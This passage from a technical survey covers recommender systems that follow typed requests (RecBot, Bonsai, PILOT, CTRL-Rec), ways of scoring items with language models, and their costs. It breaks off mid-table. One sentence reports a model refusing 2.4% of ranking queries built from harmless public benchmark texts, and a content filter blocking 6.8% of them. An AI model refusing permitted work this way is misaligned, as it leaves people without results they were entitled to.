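In RecBot, a rule is "hard" if a program can check it against an item's attributes, regardless of how strongly the person feels about it. A parent may be adamant about "nothing frightening", but if no attribute covers it, RecBot can treat the rule only as a soft preference. A developer should record separately whether a rule can be checked and how strongly the person feels about it, so that the interface can warn people when it can't guarantee a rule they consider absolute.

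The parser then handles the record in one of three ways. If the person is satisfied or makes a neutral remark, it leaves the record unchanged. If they add a compatible preference, it combines the new entry with the old ones. If they contradict an earlier preference, it changes the affected entry and keeps the rest. Phrases such as "instead of" and "no longer interested in" are signs of a contradiction.

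In one exchange on the live service, a shopper who was shown short skirts asked for long ones, then light blue, then a price around 200, and finally nothing floral. RecBot kept the earlier conditions each time, and the shopper was happy with a dress in the fourth round. The parser works from the updated record instead of the full conversation, which keeps the prompt short. A misreading can persist, though, because later rounds no longer include the original words.

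The second part, the planner, decides which of four tools to run:

1. The filter removes every item that breaks a hard constraint.
2. The matcher scores the remaining items against what the person wants.
3. The attenuator subtracts points from items that resemble what the person doesn't want.
4. The aggregator adds the two scores and ranks the items.

The formulas for the middle two steps are

match = α × text similarity + (1 − α) × history score

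penalty = −β × similarity to what is unwanted

The text similarity compares embeddings of the item and the stated preference. The history score uses the stated preference to find relevant past behavior, so a request for a dress can draw on the dresses someone has looked at before. The platform sets α, which balances the two scores, and β, the strength of the penalty.

Suppose RecBot ranked the five posts from earlier without a "crime" label. The filter couldn't remove post A, the crime report, so the attenuator would have to lower its score. If A had a match score of 0.75 and a similarity to "crime stories" of 0.9, a β of 0.5 would reduce its score to 0.30. If post C, the political quarrel, had a match score of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.3, its score would fall to 0.15, so A would still rank above C. With β at 1, A would fall to −0.15 and C to 0, putting C above A, but A would remain in the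 feed if there were too few other posts (these numbers are invented).

### What the live test measured

Tang and colleagues compared RecBot with the existing recommender for three months on the homepage of a large Asian shopping platform. Negative feedback fell by 0.71%, the variety of product categories that people clicked on rose by 1.44%, and the total value of sales rose by 1.40%. Page views and additions to shopping carts also rose slightly. These results suggest that a platform can give people more control without losing sales.

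Sales and the variety of categories people click on are weak evidence that people got what they asked for. A sale counts whether or not the product matches the command. Category variety can fall when the system does well, since someone who asks for light blue dresses and gets them has less reason to click on anything else. Negative feedback is a more direct measure, but the comparison group could only choose from preset complaints, while the RecBot group could type their own, and part of the drop in negative feedback may come from that difference.

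Negative feedback fell by 2.4% to 3.3% among people who had previously complained at low to moderately high rates, but rose by 1.6% among those who had complained most. Tang and colleagues attribute the increase to chronic dissatisfaction that better recommendations alone can't fix. The result is still disappointing, because the most frequent complainers presumably had the most feedback to give.

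In a separate, more informative check, human experts judged that RecBot's recommendations after a command fully met it in 88.9% of cases. A language model trained on their judgments classified about 180,000 interactions and arrived at 87.5%. However, the experts were judging other people's commands, and Tang and colleagues give no matching figure for the old recommender, which would have met some commands by chance.

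### Building a feed from a stated intention

RecBot adjusts a feed that already exists. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, let people build a new one on Bluesky by describing its purpose. Their system, also called Bonsai, works in four stages:

1. **Planning.** A language model turns the description into a list of suggested sources and a list of preferences, which the person can edit.
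2. **Sourcing.** The system collects recent posts from the chosen accounts, feeds, hashtags and searches.
3. **Curating.** A language model scores each post against the preferences and drops those that the person never wants to see.
4. **Ranking.** The system orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions that the person chooses.

Each preference in the record is a piece of plain text with one of four labels: "strongly preferred", "preferred", "shown less often" or "never shown". The person can rewrite the text without learning rule syntax, and the program can still use the labels to distinguish a ban from a mild dislike.

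The sources matter as much as the preferences, since scoring can't produce town news if no source covers the town. One participant asked Bonsai for posts by local people and for accounts followed by people the participant already followed. Bonsai had no data for either request but offered suggestions anyway, and the participant found the resulting feed overwhelming. An interface should show users which stored preferences it can't carry out.

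Fifteen Bluesky users, nearly all academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Fifteen of the feeds included instructions to remove or reduce something. Seven annotators checked posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds. They rated 70% relevant or better and judged that 7% should have been excluded. As with RecBot, the people who wrote the preferences did not make these judgments.

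Participants found it easy to get started but disagreed about whether further editing was worthwhile. Four put in considerable effort and thought it was. Five made small changes and stopped once the feed was good enough. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either abandoned it or started another. Several participants couldn't tell which source a post had come from, so they didn't know what to change.

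Writing preferences down also had an unexpected drawback. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health but felt wrong saying so, since the people living through it couldn't ignore it. On the other hand, one participant enjoyed liking posts without worrying that the feed would fill up with similar ones, because Bonsai doesn't use likes to interpret preferences.

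### A store that shows where each preference came from

In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) concentrated on what happens when the record is wrong. Their Bluesky system, PILOT, puts every preference in one visible store. Each entry shows whether it came from a button on a post, a manual edit or a language model's suggestion. People can pause, edit or delete an entry, or return the whole store to an earlier state.

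When someone types a request, PILOT's language model proposes up to eight rules, which take effect only if the person accepts them. The model also tags each post with up to five topics, but it never scores or reranks posts. An ordinary program applies the rules, so the same posts, rules and time always produce the same order. For each post, the program saves which rules matched and whether they hid the post, and the explanations come from that record.

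The model can still affect the ranking through its tags. If it wrongly tags the library reopening as "crime", a crime filter will remove the post. PILOT reduces this risk by requiring a closer match for exclusions than for other rules, because people may not notice when a rule wrongly hides a post. The fullest version also marks hidden posts so people can find such mistakes.

Seven people tried an early version limited to keyword and author rules. Ten people then compared three versions of the expanded system. The first had only simple buttons on posts. The second added the store, filters and typed requests. The third added topic matching, adjustable weights, explanations and history.

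When people used buttons, the system often recorded the wrong preference. One person pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system recorded a dislike of art and design. Keywords didn't work well for a participant who wanted opinion articles because, as they pointed out, such articles rarely contain the word "opinion". Topic matching helped with some of these cases, but people still had no direct way to ask for a genre or a credible source.

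Seeing the record did not by itself make people trust it. Eight of the ten trusted the buttons to interpret them correctly, six trusted the second version, and nine trusted the third. The numbers are small, but the interviews suggest that fewer people trusted the second version because it showed them their rules without showing what the rules did. In the third, one participant discovered that a filter matched no posts, and said they had been about to add more filters.

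With every control available, nine of the ten still used the buttons, and only four typed a request. Seven expected to open the store only every week or two. Between visits, quick reactions can leave entries that are too broad, out of date or in conflict. Goyal and colleagues call the resulting work "preference debt". They recommend recording each entry's age, scope and effect so that the system can point out contradictions and ask about old preferences. Temporary entries could also expire.

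Some wishes concern the feed as a whole and don't fit into any entry. Six participants wanted more variety or balance, but every rule in PILOT applies to one post at a time. One person wanted about 10% of the feed to be chosen without regard to their preferences. To hold such wishes, a record would need a separate setting for the whole feed.

### When a later message changes an earlier one

The simplest change of mind replaces one preference with another, as when a shopper looking for a Windows computer decides to buy a Mac. Tang and colleagues tested this with shoppers simulated by GPT-4.1, who switched to a different target product in the third of five rounds. On data from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, the GPT-4.1 version of RecBot ranked the target in its top five in 41% of conversations without a switch and 23% of those with one. Some of that drop is unavoidable because a switch leaves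 fewer rounds to find the new target, but it still suggests that old preferences can get in the way of new ones.

Exceptions are harder, because the old preference still mostly applies. Suppose the person who wrote "Calm news about my town. No crime stories." later adds, "crime is fine if it is about my street." The person lives on Mill Street. A good record would look like this after the second message:

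| Preference | Direction | Strictness | Exception | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm tone | Wanted | Soft | None | First message |
| News about the town | Wanted | Soft | None | First message |
| Crime stories | Unwanted | Hard | Stories about Mill Street | First message, changed by the second |

Post A, about a crime elsewhere in town, is still excluded. "Two arrested after Mill Street break-in" can now appear, but it gets no bonus, because "fine" means the person will accept such stories, not that they want more of them. The preference for a calm tone may still lower its score.

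A parser can get this wrong in two obvious ways. It might treat the message as a reversal and delete the ban, which would bring back post A. Or it might treat the message as a new interest, add "crime on my street" to the list of wanted topics, and leave the ban in place. The record would then contradict itself, and the outcome would depend on which rule the ranking program applied first.

In PILOT, the second mistake would have no effect on the feed. The program applies exclusions first, so it would remove the Mill Street story before considering any rule that includes it. Weights offer a partial workaround. The person could replace the ban with a weight of −3 for crime and add a weight of +3 for Mill Street. The two would cancel out for a break-in on the street. But all other posts about Mill Street would gain three points, and crime stories from elsewhere could return. PILOT calculates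 priority as

priority = −g × ln(2 + age in hours) + total weight

Under the "balanced" setting, g is 1.8. A one-hour-old crime report from across town would score −1.8 × ln 3 − 3, or about −4.98. A neutral post from 24 hours ago would score −1.8 × ln 26, or about −5.86. The crime report would rank higher despite its penalty, even though the person doesn't want to see it.

In Bonsai, the person could change the text beside "never shown" to "crime stories, except about Mill Street". The edit is easy, but a language model has to apply the exception correctly to every post. RecBot's rule for contradictions also changes only the affected entry, but its filter could enforce the edited entry only if posts had labels for both crime and location.

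Without the address, any of these systems would have to ask which street the person means. It should also show the revised rule before applying it, with a button to undo the change. Keeping the original message next to the entry would help the person, or a better model, correct a misreading later.

### Who holds the profile

A readable profile can still be under someone else's control. Bonsai and PILOT each store people's feed settings on their own servers. This keeps the record separate from Bluesky's default feed, but people depend on whoever runs the extra service. Goyal and colleagues note that a platform may benefit from keeping its model of a person's preferences to itself, so whether people can move or delete a profile depends on governance as well as design.

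Li and colleagues at Amazon propose keeping the profile on the person's own device, or in an online space reserved for them. Software there converts the weighted interests into an embedding and sends it to a service, such as a news site or bookshop, which returns the closest items in its catalogue. The service never receives the reading history or the text of the profile. A new service could offer personal recommendations without first collecting data on its visitors.

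A profile can move between services only if they use the same embedding model, because numbers from one model can't be used with another. Otherwise, the person's software would have to fit a separate version of the profile to each model. The researchers tested news and books separately and did not move any profile between services, so portability still needs testing.

Plain text is easier to move between services, since any service with a language model can read "no crime stories, except about Mill Street". Other parts of a record may not work elsewhere. A rule that blocks a Bluesky account has no effect in a bookshop, and a weight of +3 has no fixed meaning outside PILOT. An export file could therefore include both the sentence and the structured fields, so that a new service can use the fields it recognizes and rely on the text for the rest.

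People may not want to move all their preferences from one service to another. Participants in the early PILOT study preferred to keep preferences specific to each feed, and one compared this to separating personal and professional life. A profile can also reveal where someone lives or which subjects distress them. People should be able to choose which entries to share, since a bookshop, for example, doesn't need the entry about Mill Street.

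## Scoring items against a request with a language model

To apply a stored preference such as "calm tone", the system must work out which posts are calm. A language model can assess the candidates one at a time, in pairs, in small groups or all together. The grouping affects how many model calls each ranking takes and which kinds of request the system can follow. Embedding similarity takes less computation because it only compares numerical representations of the request and the posts.

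### Five ways to compare items with a request

For the request "Calm news about my town. No crime stories.", the methods might look like this (the wording is invented):

| Method | Question to the model | Output | Calls for n items | Calls for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time (pointwise) | "Does this post fit the request?" | A score | n | 100 |
| Pairs (pairwise) | "Which of these two posts fits better?" | A winner | n(n − 1)/2 | 4,950 |
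| Whole list (listwise) | "Put these posts in order of fit." | A ranking | 1 | 1 |
| Small groups (groupwise) | "Which of these five posts fits best?" | The best of the group | About n/4 to find the best item | 25 |
| Embedding similarity | None | A similarity | 1, for the request | 1 |

Like the scores from X's ranking model, pointwise scores don't depend on the other candidates, so the system can reuse them and run the model calls in parallel. Pointwise scoring also suits items with several texts, such as a hotel with many reviews. *Multimodal Item Scoring for Natural Language Recommendation via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) scores each passage separately, then combines the results into a score for the item.

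*RLPO* (2026), a paper on ranking reviews, points out that a model scoring items separately can't account for repetition among the top results. If six accounts post about the library reopening, all six posts may score 0.95 and fill the screen. *ListK* (2026), a paper on sorting database records by meaning, adds that these pointwise scores are often unreliable without calibration, an adjustment that makes a score of 0.8 mean the same thing for every item.

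With pairs, the model only has to choose which of two posts fits better. *Precise Zero-Shot Pointwise Ranking with LLMs through Post-Aggregated Global Context Information* (2025) describes a simple way to turn the answers into a ranking by counting each item's wins. If A, the crime report, has already been removed, the other four posts form six pairs. D might win three of its comparisons, B two, C one and E none, which gives the order D, B, C, E. Sorting algorithms need fewer comparisons. A bubble sort that stops once it has found the top ten of 100 items takes 945 calls, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. But sorting assumes consistent answers. If the model picks D over B, B over C and C over D, the result depends on which pairs the algorithm checks.

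A whole-list prompt can rank 20 items in one call, while sorting them by pairs takes at least 62 comparisons in the worst case with any algorithm. Long lists are harder for models, so developers often use a sliding window. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses windows of 20 items that move 10 places at a time. With 100 candidates, the model ranks places 81 to 100, then 71 to 90, and so on up to places 1 to 20, which takes nine calls. A good item can move from the bottom of the list to the top, but the order in which the prompt lists the items can also affect the result.

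Comparing items in small groups is a compromise. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) describes prompts that compare several items at once and tournaments that build a ranking from partial results. If the model picks the best post from each group of five, finding the best of 100 posts takes 20 calls in the first round, four in the second and one in the final, for a total of 25. To find the next best, the system removes the winner and repeats only the three groups that post had won. Finding the top ten takes at most 52 calls in total.

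Once the items' embeddings have been computed, embedding similarity needs only one short model call, to embed the request. The rest is arithmetic, so this is the only one of the five methods that can score a huge catalogue while someone waits. However, it handles negation badly, and the embedding of "no crime stories" may be close to those of crime stories.

### Reading a score from probabilities

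A pointwise prompt can ask the model to write a number, but there is often a better way to get one. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a raw value, called a logit, for every token it could write next. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. If the prompt asks for 1 (fits) or 0 (doesn't fit), the system can ignore the digit the model would write and use the two logits. Lyu and Xia (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking*, calculate the score this way:

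score = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁))

Here z₁ is the logit for "1" and z₀ is the logit for "0". If z₁ is 2.94 higher than z₀ for the library reopening, the score is 0.95. If it is 2.20 higher for the bus route, the score is 0.90. If the model had written its answers instead, both posts would have received a 1, and the system couldn't have ranked one above the other.

The same method works for a whole list. The system gives each candidate a one-token label, asks the model which candidate fits best, and ranks the candidates by the probabilities of their labels, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Unlike scores for items judged separately, these add up to 1 across the list, so they measure each item's chance of being the first choice. If five posts all fit the request perfectly, each gets about 0.2. The scores are fine for sorting, but a system shouldn't compare them with a fixed cutoff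 or add them to base scores, because they change with the other candidates.

Companies that offer models over the internet may not reveal the probability of every token. Lyu and Xia could get probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens from OpenAI's interface, so they had GPT-6-Sol write out its rankings. Longer lists take longer to write, and the median delay rose from 1.3 seconds for 20 books to 6.4 seconds for 200.

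Some newer services return a probability for every option in a fixed list. Lyu and Xia tested two of them, Jev from the company TypeSafe and Decisions from OpenAI. Jev took 0.26 seconds for 200 books, and Decisions took 0.19 seconds.

### Ties, missing items and invented items

Scores that a model writes out often tie. Popowski and colleagues ask for a rating from 0.0 to 1.0 with one decimal place, which allows only 11 values. In a set of 100 posts, at least ten must therefore have the same rating.

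Probabilities can tie too. Lyu and Xia gave Decisions sets of 200 films and TV products in three different orders and checked how ties affected the results. Their figures imply that for about a third of the people, the right item missed the top ten in all three orders but could have made it in at least one if the program had broken ties at random. It is sensible to break ties by base score, so that predicted behavior affects the order only among items that score equally against the request.

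When a model writes a ranking, it may leave items out. Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025), in *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, kept the order of the items the model returned and put the rest in random order. If the model returned no ranking, they tried up to five more times and then used a random one. Another common solution, described by Qiao and colleagues, is to add the missing items at the end in their original order.

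Both solutions are risky when the request excludes something. Given the request "No crime stories", a model may leave out post A because it is a crime story, and a program that treats the omission as a mistake will put it back. The system should therefore apply exclusions before it requests a ranking, or have the model list the excluded items separately.

A model can also repeat an item or invent one. The usual precaution is to number the candidates, have the model return only numbers, and discard repeats and numbers not on the list. A program that instead reads the model's probabilities for fixed labels avoids missing and invented items altogether, because it looks up only the labels it assigned.

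### Filtering first, then rating

Popowski and colleagues found that a model given a single prompt could rate posts highly even when they covered subjects the person had excluded, because they had other qualities the person wanted. For example, if someone asks for calm town news but excludes crime, a crime report from the right town, written in a calm and factual tone, still meets most of the request. If the model weighs these qualities against each other, the report may score well.

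They therefore split the job into two steps, as search engines often do. First, a model turns the feed description into a short paragraph of broad topics, including neighboring ones, and checks posts against it in batches of ten. A post gets 1 if it fits, 0.5 if it partly fits and is closer to relevant, 0.4 if it partly fits but is closer to irrelevant, and 0 if it doesn't fit. The prompt is written like a computer program, with instructions to forget the other posts and look at one at a time. In their tests, the results agreed closely with those from checking posts singly, and much more closely than the results from a simpler batch prompt did. In the second step, the model rates each remaining post separately against the full description.

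Filtering posts before rating them also reduces the number of model calls. Filtering 10,000 posts in batches of ten takes 1,000 calls. If 300 posts pass, rating them brings the total to 1,300, compared with 10,000 calls to rate every post. The whole process took less than five minutes per feed, which is acceptable for setting up a new feed but too slow for someone waiting for the result of a request they just typed.

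A broad topic filter may not enforce exclusions. The topic paragraph is supposed to list high-level subjects without qualifications. For the example request, it might say only "local news and community events". A local crime report would then pass the filter, and the second prompt would have to catch it. It is safer to check a hard constraint with a separate yes-or-no question, such as "Is this post a crime story?"

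Applied to the five posts, that question removes A. The model then rates the others (the scores are invented):

| Post | Crime story? | Request score |
|---|---|---|
| D, library reopening | No | 0.95 |
| B, new bus route | No | 0.90 |
| C, national political quarrel | No | 0.20 |
| E, celebrity video | No | 0.10 |
| A, local crime report | Yes | Removed (0.05 without the filter) |

C scores slightly higher than E because it is at least news. Without the filter, A would come last with 0.05, but it could rise again once the platform adds the base scores. The platform also has to decide whether to show C and E at all, since their scores are low. A cutoff of 0.5 would leave only two posts, so the platform might prefer to look for more candidates.

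### Generating the items directly

All these methods need a list of candidates or a set of prepared embeddings. Another kind of recommender generates the identifiers of suitable items directly, much as a language model generates words. Paischer, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Discerning with LLM-Enhanced Generative Retrieval*, built one, called Mender, that takes a written preference into account. It works in three steps:

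1. The system converts each item's description into an embedding and then into a short series of codes. Similar items have similar codes.
2. A small language model reads the preference together with descriptions of the person's recent purchases.
3. A second network generates the codes of the next item to recommend, one code at a time.

Mender doesn't score each item separately, so it can work with very large catalogues. On Amazon beauty products, the item the person went on to choose was in Mender's top ten 9.4% of the time, compared with 6.8% for TIGER, a similar recommender that uses only past purchases. Part of the improvement may come from Mender's use of item descriptions, since TIGER works with codes alone.

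The researchers also tested whether a preference could steer the system away from the item the person chose next. When the preference matched a product very similar to that item, the product appeared in the top ten 8.4% of the time, compared with 1.6% when the preference matched a very different product. This is a serious weakness in a system that handles requests, because people often make requests when they want something their history doesn't suggest.

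Mender also handled dislikes poorly. In this test, it had to rank an item in the top ten when the preference was positive and outside the top ten when it was negative. Mender did both for 0.5% of the beauty items. This figure may understate how well it handles dislikes, because the test gave it no purchase history and it may often have failed to find the item even with the positive preference. Adding examples of such preferences to the training data improved the results, but only when they included both likes and dislikes. Using a much larger language model also helped.

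In the Mender study, a language model wrote the preferences based on people's reviews, and participants in a small check judged about three-quarters of these preferences correct. The study therefore doesn't show how Mender would handle requests that people typed themselves. A developer should still filter Mender's output to enforce a rule such as "never war films".

### What the comparisons found

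Early studies of document search generally found that comparing documents worked better than scoring them one at a time. Recent results on recommendation data are less clear, and the best method depends on the model.

Lyu and Xia gave ten rankers the same candidates, taken from Amazon reviews of films and TV, video games, and books. Each set contained the item the person went on to choose, plus the items SASRec, a conventional recommender, had ranked highest for them. The language models saw descriptions of the person's last ten items. Lyu and Xia scored the rankings with NDCG@10, which is 1 if the right item comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, and 0 if it falls outside the top ten. The table shows selected results for books. The random-order figures are calculated from the formula, and the delays are medians per person.

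| Method | Score, 20 items | Score, 100 items | Delay, 20 items | Delay, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.227 | 0.045 | None | None |
| SASRec | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.001 s | 0.001 s |
| Qwen2.5 7B, one at a time | 0.347 | 0.115 | 1.5 s | 7.5 s |
| Qwen2.5 7B, whole list | 0.293 | 0.062 | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Qwen2.5 32B, one at a time | 0.295 | 0.072 | 6.2 s | 31.1 s |
| Qwen2.5 32B, whole list | 0.351 | 0.070 | 0.8 s | 3.1 s |
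| GPT-6-Sol, whole list | 0.444 | 0.225 | 1.3 s | 3.3 s |
| Decisions | 0.361 | 0.168 | 0.14 s | 0.17 s |
| Jev | 0.406 | 0.191 | 0.15 s | 0.20 s |

SASRec does worse than chance with 20 items because the 19 items listed with the correct one are those SASRec ranked highest, so the correct item often ends up near the bottom. Random order is therefore a fairer baseline for short lists, and some results look less impressive against it. For 20 films and TV products, GPT-6-Sol scored 0.307, not far above the 0.227 expected by chance.

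The smaller Qwen model did better when it scored items one at a time than when it ranked the whole list, in all 12 combinations of product type and list size. For the larger one, each method did better in six. GPT-6-Sol ranked whole lists and had the highest score in all 12. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that whole-list ranking often does worse than simpler methods unless the list is very short. Lyu and Xia's results suggest that this is mainly a problem for weaker models. But one-at-a-time scoring might have been even more accurate with GPT, and they dropped it after a pilot study because it was too slow. They did not test comparing items in pairs.

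Decisions ran on GPT-6-Luna, and Lyu and Xia also tested that model by having it write out the ranking, which allows a nearly direct comparison of probabilities and written rankings. With 20 items, the written rankings did better for two of the three product types. With 200, the probabilities did better for all three and took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 4 to 12 seconds for writing. So for long lists, it seems better not to have this model write out the ranking.

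GPT-6-Sol's lead over Jev was statistically significant in only six of the 12 cases, and Jev was many times faster. Jev also beat Decisions in all 12. But in a second test with 20 items and a different selection of people, Decisions beat Jev for all three product types. Developers should therefore test these services on their own users and items before choosing one.

The delays are hard to compare directly because the Qwen models ran on a single graphics processor, while the times for GPT-6-Sol, Jev and Decisions include sending data over the internet to the companies' own hardware. Spreading one-at-a-time calls over many processors would cut the 31-second wait, but not the amount of computing.

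Lyu and Xia's test involved no stated requests. Guessing which book someone will choose next is hard because people are unpredictable, whereas deciding whether a post is a crime story mostly requires reading it. Language models should do much better at the second task, and the methods could rank differently on it. The findings on speed are more likely to carry over to stated requests.

### Which prompts helped

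Kusano and colleagues compared 23 prompts on eight datasets, including news, recipes, businesses and several kinds of product. They tested 12 models in all, though only the cheaper ones received nearly every prompt. Each model ranked ten items, one of which the person had actually chosen. The table shows NDCG@3, which counts only the top three places, for 1,600 people:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
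|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.458 | 0.439 | 0.432 |
| Restate the task in more detail first | 0.481 | 0.467 | 0.445 |
| Consider the principles behind the question first | 0.476 | 0.481 | 0.460 |
| Work through set steps of observation and reasoning | 0.487 | 0.495 | 0.369 |
| Pretend to be the person | 0.408 | 0.447 | 0.411 |

The step-by-step format in the fourth row was the best prompt for two models and the worst for the third. With this format, GPT-4o mini often failed to finish the task, returning three items or fewer in 21.5% of cases, compared with 1.7% for the plain instruction. General encouragement, such as telling the model to take a deep breath or that someone's career was at stake, rarely helped. Summarizing the item descriptions to shorten the prompt tended to lower accuracy.

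Stronger models gained little from elaborate prompts. On a smaller sample of 160 people, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.621 with the plain instruction, for a total of $3.85. Having the model restate the task first gave the same score but cost $9.23. Turning on its extended reasoning lowered the score to 0.555 and doubled the cost. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.550 for $1.15 when it restated the task.

All of these models are now out of date, but starting with a plain prompt and keeping only the additions that improve the results still makes sense. The prompts that helped had the model think about the task or the person's tastes before ranking. They may help less when the person has written a request, because it already includes some of what the model would otherwise have to work out.

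Prompts can also contain instructions about the list as a whole. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used real news consumption histories to rerank YouTube's sidebar videos. Reranking with a basic prompt made the results more personal, but it also showed more conspiratorial and extremist material to people whose histories already contained some. When told to stay on topic, broaden the range of viewpoints and reduce such material, the model produced a less extreme and more varied list, with a modest loss of relevance.

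### Choosing a method

List size and delay narrow the choice first:

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Thousands of candidates and someone waiting | Embedding similarity to make a short list, then one of the methods below |
| Up to about 200 candidates and less than half a second | One call that returns a probability for each item |
| Up to about 200 candidates and several seconds | A strong model that ranks the whole list |
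| Nobody waiting, as when a feed is prepared overnight | One item at a time, with stored scores |

The type of request matters just as much:

| Request or use | Method |
|---|---|
| A hard constraint, such as "no crime stories" | A yes-or-no question about each item, before any ranking |
| A soft preference that the system will add to the base score or compare with a cutoff | One item at a time |
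| A wish about the whole feed, such as more variety | The whole list, or windows of about 20 items |
| A close choice between a few good items | Pairs (45 calls for ten items) |

One request may need several methods. Suppose the person adds "and not five posts about the same thing" to the request for calm town news, and retrieval returns 100 candidates. The system could ask 100 yes-or-no questions about crime in parallel, one per post. If 60 posts remain, it could rate each one for calm and closeness to the town, then give the model the best 20 as a list and have it spread out posts about the same thing. This takes 161 calls. A smaller model trained for the purpose could handle all but the last, since each is a short question about a single post.

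## Answering requests quickly over a large catalogue

Most of the scoring methods described so far work on a short list of candidates. If the retrieval step doesn't use the request to choose that list, the list may contain nothing the person asked for. Scoring the whole catalogue against the request would solve this, but a language model can't process millions of posts while someone waits. Practical systems therefore do most of the processing before the request arrives.

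### The price of reading every post

Scoring m items one at a time takes m model calls for every new request. Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, provides prices for an estimate. Gruber had 31 systems rank search results, including many decision models, the kind that Jev and Decisions belong to. These are the November 2026 costs of ranking lists of 100 web passages:

| Model | Calls per list | Cost per 1,000 lists | Median delay |
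|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider v1.2, one at a time | 100 | $0.40 | Not reported |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2, whole list | 1 | $0.20 | 0.61 s |
| GPT-6 Luna (Decisions), whole list | 1 | $0.93 | 0.42 s |
| Voyage Rerank 3 | 1 | $0.45 | 0.52 s |
| Cohere Rerank 4 Pro | 1 | $2.50 | 0.70 s |

In the first row, each call uses about 200 tokens, enough for a short post, the request and the instructions. At Perplexity's price of $0.02 per million tokens, a call costs $0.000004. Reading all the posts on a platform with 10 million recent posts would cost $40 per request, or $40 million a day for a million daily requests. Reading 100 candidates would cost $0.0004 per request, or $400 a day. A general-purpose model costs more. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists its low-cost Luna model at $0.20 per million input tokens, which makes each of these costs ten times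 higher.

Scoring every post would also take too long. In Lyu and Xia's tests, a model with 7 billion parameters took 7.5 seconds to score 100 books one at a time on a single graphics processor. At that rate, scoring 10 million posts would take almost nine days on one processor, or 75 seconds on 10,000.

Ranking a whole list in one call costs less than scoring items one at a time because the model processes the request only once. The saving is largest for short texts. Gruber found that scoring one at a time cost about four times as much for short social media posts, but nearly the same for long documents. Running a model several times to make its ranking more stable multiplies the cost of either method.

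A single call also means that one blocked text can lose the ranking for the whole list. Google's content filter blocked 6.8% of the queries in Gruber's tests because of words in the candidates, and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%, although all the texts came from public benchmarks. News feeds contain a lot of crime and violence, so a developer should have a fallback, such as the base scores with the person's exclusions already applied.

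### What reranking can't recover

Suppose one post in 10,000 is about the person's town. The platform's 10 million posts then include 1,000 that might suit the request for calm town news. But if retrieval picked 100 candidates at random, 99 lists in 100 would contain none of them. Retrieval based on behavior does better for someone who already reads local news, but it helps much less when the person has just moved to the town.

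In an extreme case from Gruber's tests, a keyword search put a relevant document among the first 100 results for only 18% to 20% of queries in two sets of questions about mathematical theorems. Even a perfect reranker of those 100 results would have failed on the other queries.

The best production evidence comes from Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, which describes the system behind Instagram's "Your Algorithm" settings. People see short phrases that describe their interests and can add or remove them. For each interest, the system looks for videos in four ways:

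- a keyword search with the phrase and reworded versions of it
- a search for videos similar to relevant ones in the person's history
- an embedding search
- a model that generates candidates directly

The researchers randomly assigned users to groups and switched off more of the system in each successive group. They measured the share of newly added interests that led to at least one matching video on the same day. Removing the extra ranking points for new interests lowered this share by 8.7 percentage points. Also removing the places reserved near the top of the feed lowered it by another 11.1 points, and removing request-driven retrieval as well lowered it by a further 13.7.

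Retrieval made the largest single difference, but ranking and placement together made a larger one. These contributions depend on the order in which the components were removed. Retrieval was removed last, so its 13.7 points measure its contribution when the ranking no longer favoured the videos it found. Many interests still got a match with all of these components switched off, because the ordinary recommender sometimes shows a suitable video by chance. In normal operation, the average user got a same-day match for 79.6% of new interests.

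### How CTRL-Rec prepares for requests

Carroll and colleagues designed CTRL-Rec so that a request can affect retrieval without a model call for every item. It relies on distillation, which means training a small, cheap model to reproduce the judgments of a large one. They built it with MovieLens, a public dataset of about 32 million ratings of 87,000 films, in four steps:

1. Claude 3.5 wrote a summary of each film, covering its plot, themes, tone and any content that might make it unsuitable for some viewers.
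2. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented requests of ten types.
3. Llama 3.1 70B judged how well randomly chosen films fit those requests, producing 220,000 judgments.
4. The researchers trained two smaller models, called encoders, to reproduce the judgments.

The ten types cover much more than genre (some of the examples are paraphrased):

| Type of request | Example |
|---|---|
| One-time | "need something short" |
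| Long-term | Never recommend war films |
| Aspirational | Help me learn to appreciate silent films |
| Changing | I used to like action films, now I want dramas |
| Ambiguous | "something gentle" |
| Similarity | "like Blade Runner but comedic" |
| Specialist filter | Films shot with a particular camera technique |
| Simple filter | Films with a certain kind of character |
| Logical filter | "Horror from 1990s BUT NOT zombies" |
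| Refinement | "more diverse than lately" |

Llama rated each film from 1 to 5. To calculate a film's score, the researchers multiplied each possible rating by the probability Llama gave it and added the results. If Llama gave probabilities of 10% to a 3, 60% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the score would be 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5, or 4.2.

The first encoder, f, turns the request and information about the user into an embedding. The second, g, does the same for the item's description. Training adjusts both so that

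v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

As before, v is the request score for user u, item i and request r. The dot denotes a dot product, in which the system multiplies each number in one embedding by the corresponding number in the other and adds the results. This arrangement is called a dual encoder, or two-tower model.

To see how it works, suppose the embeddings have only two numbers, one for how local a post is and one for how heated. Real embeddings have many more, and the individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings. The request for calm town news might become (1, −1), which gives these scores (all invented):

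| Post | Embedding | Calculation | Request score |
|---|---|---|---|
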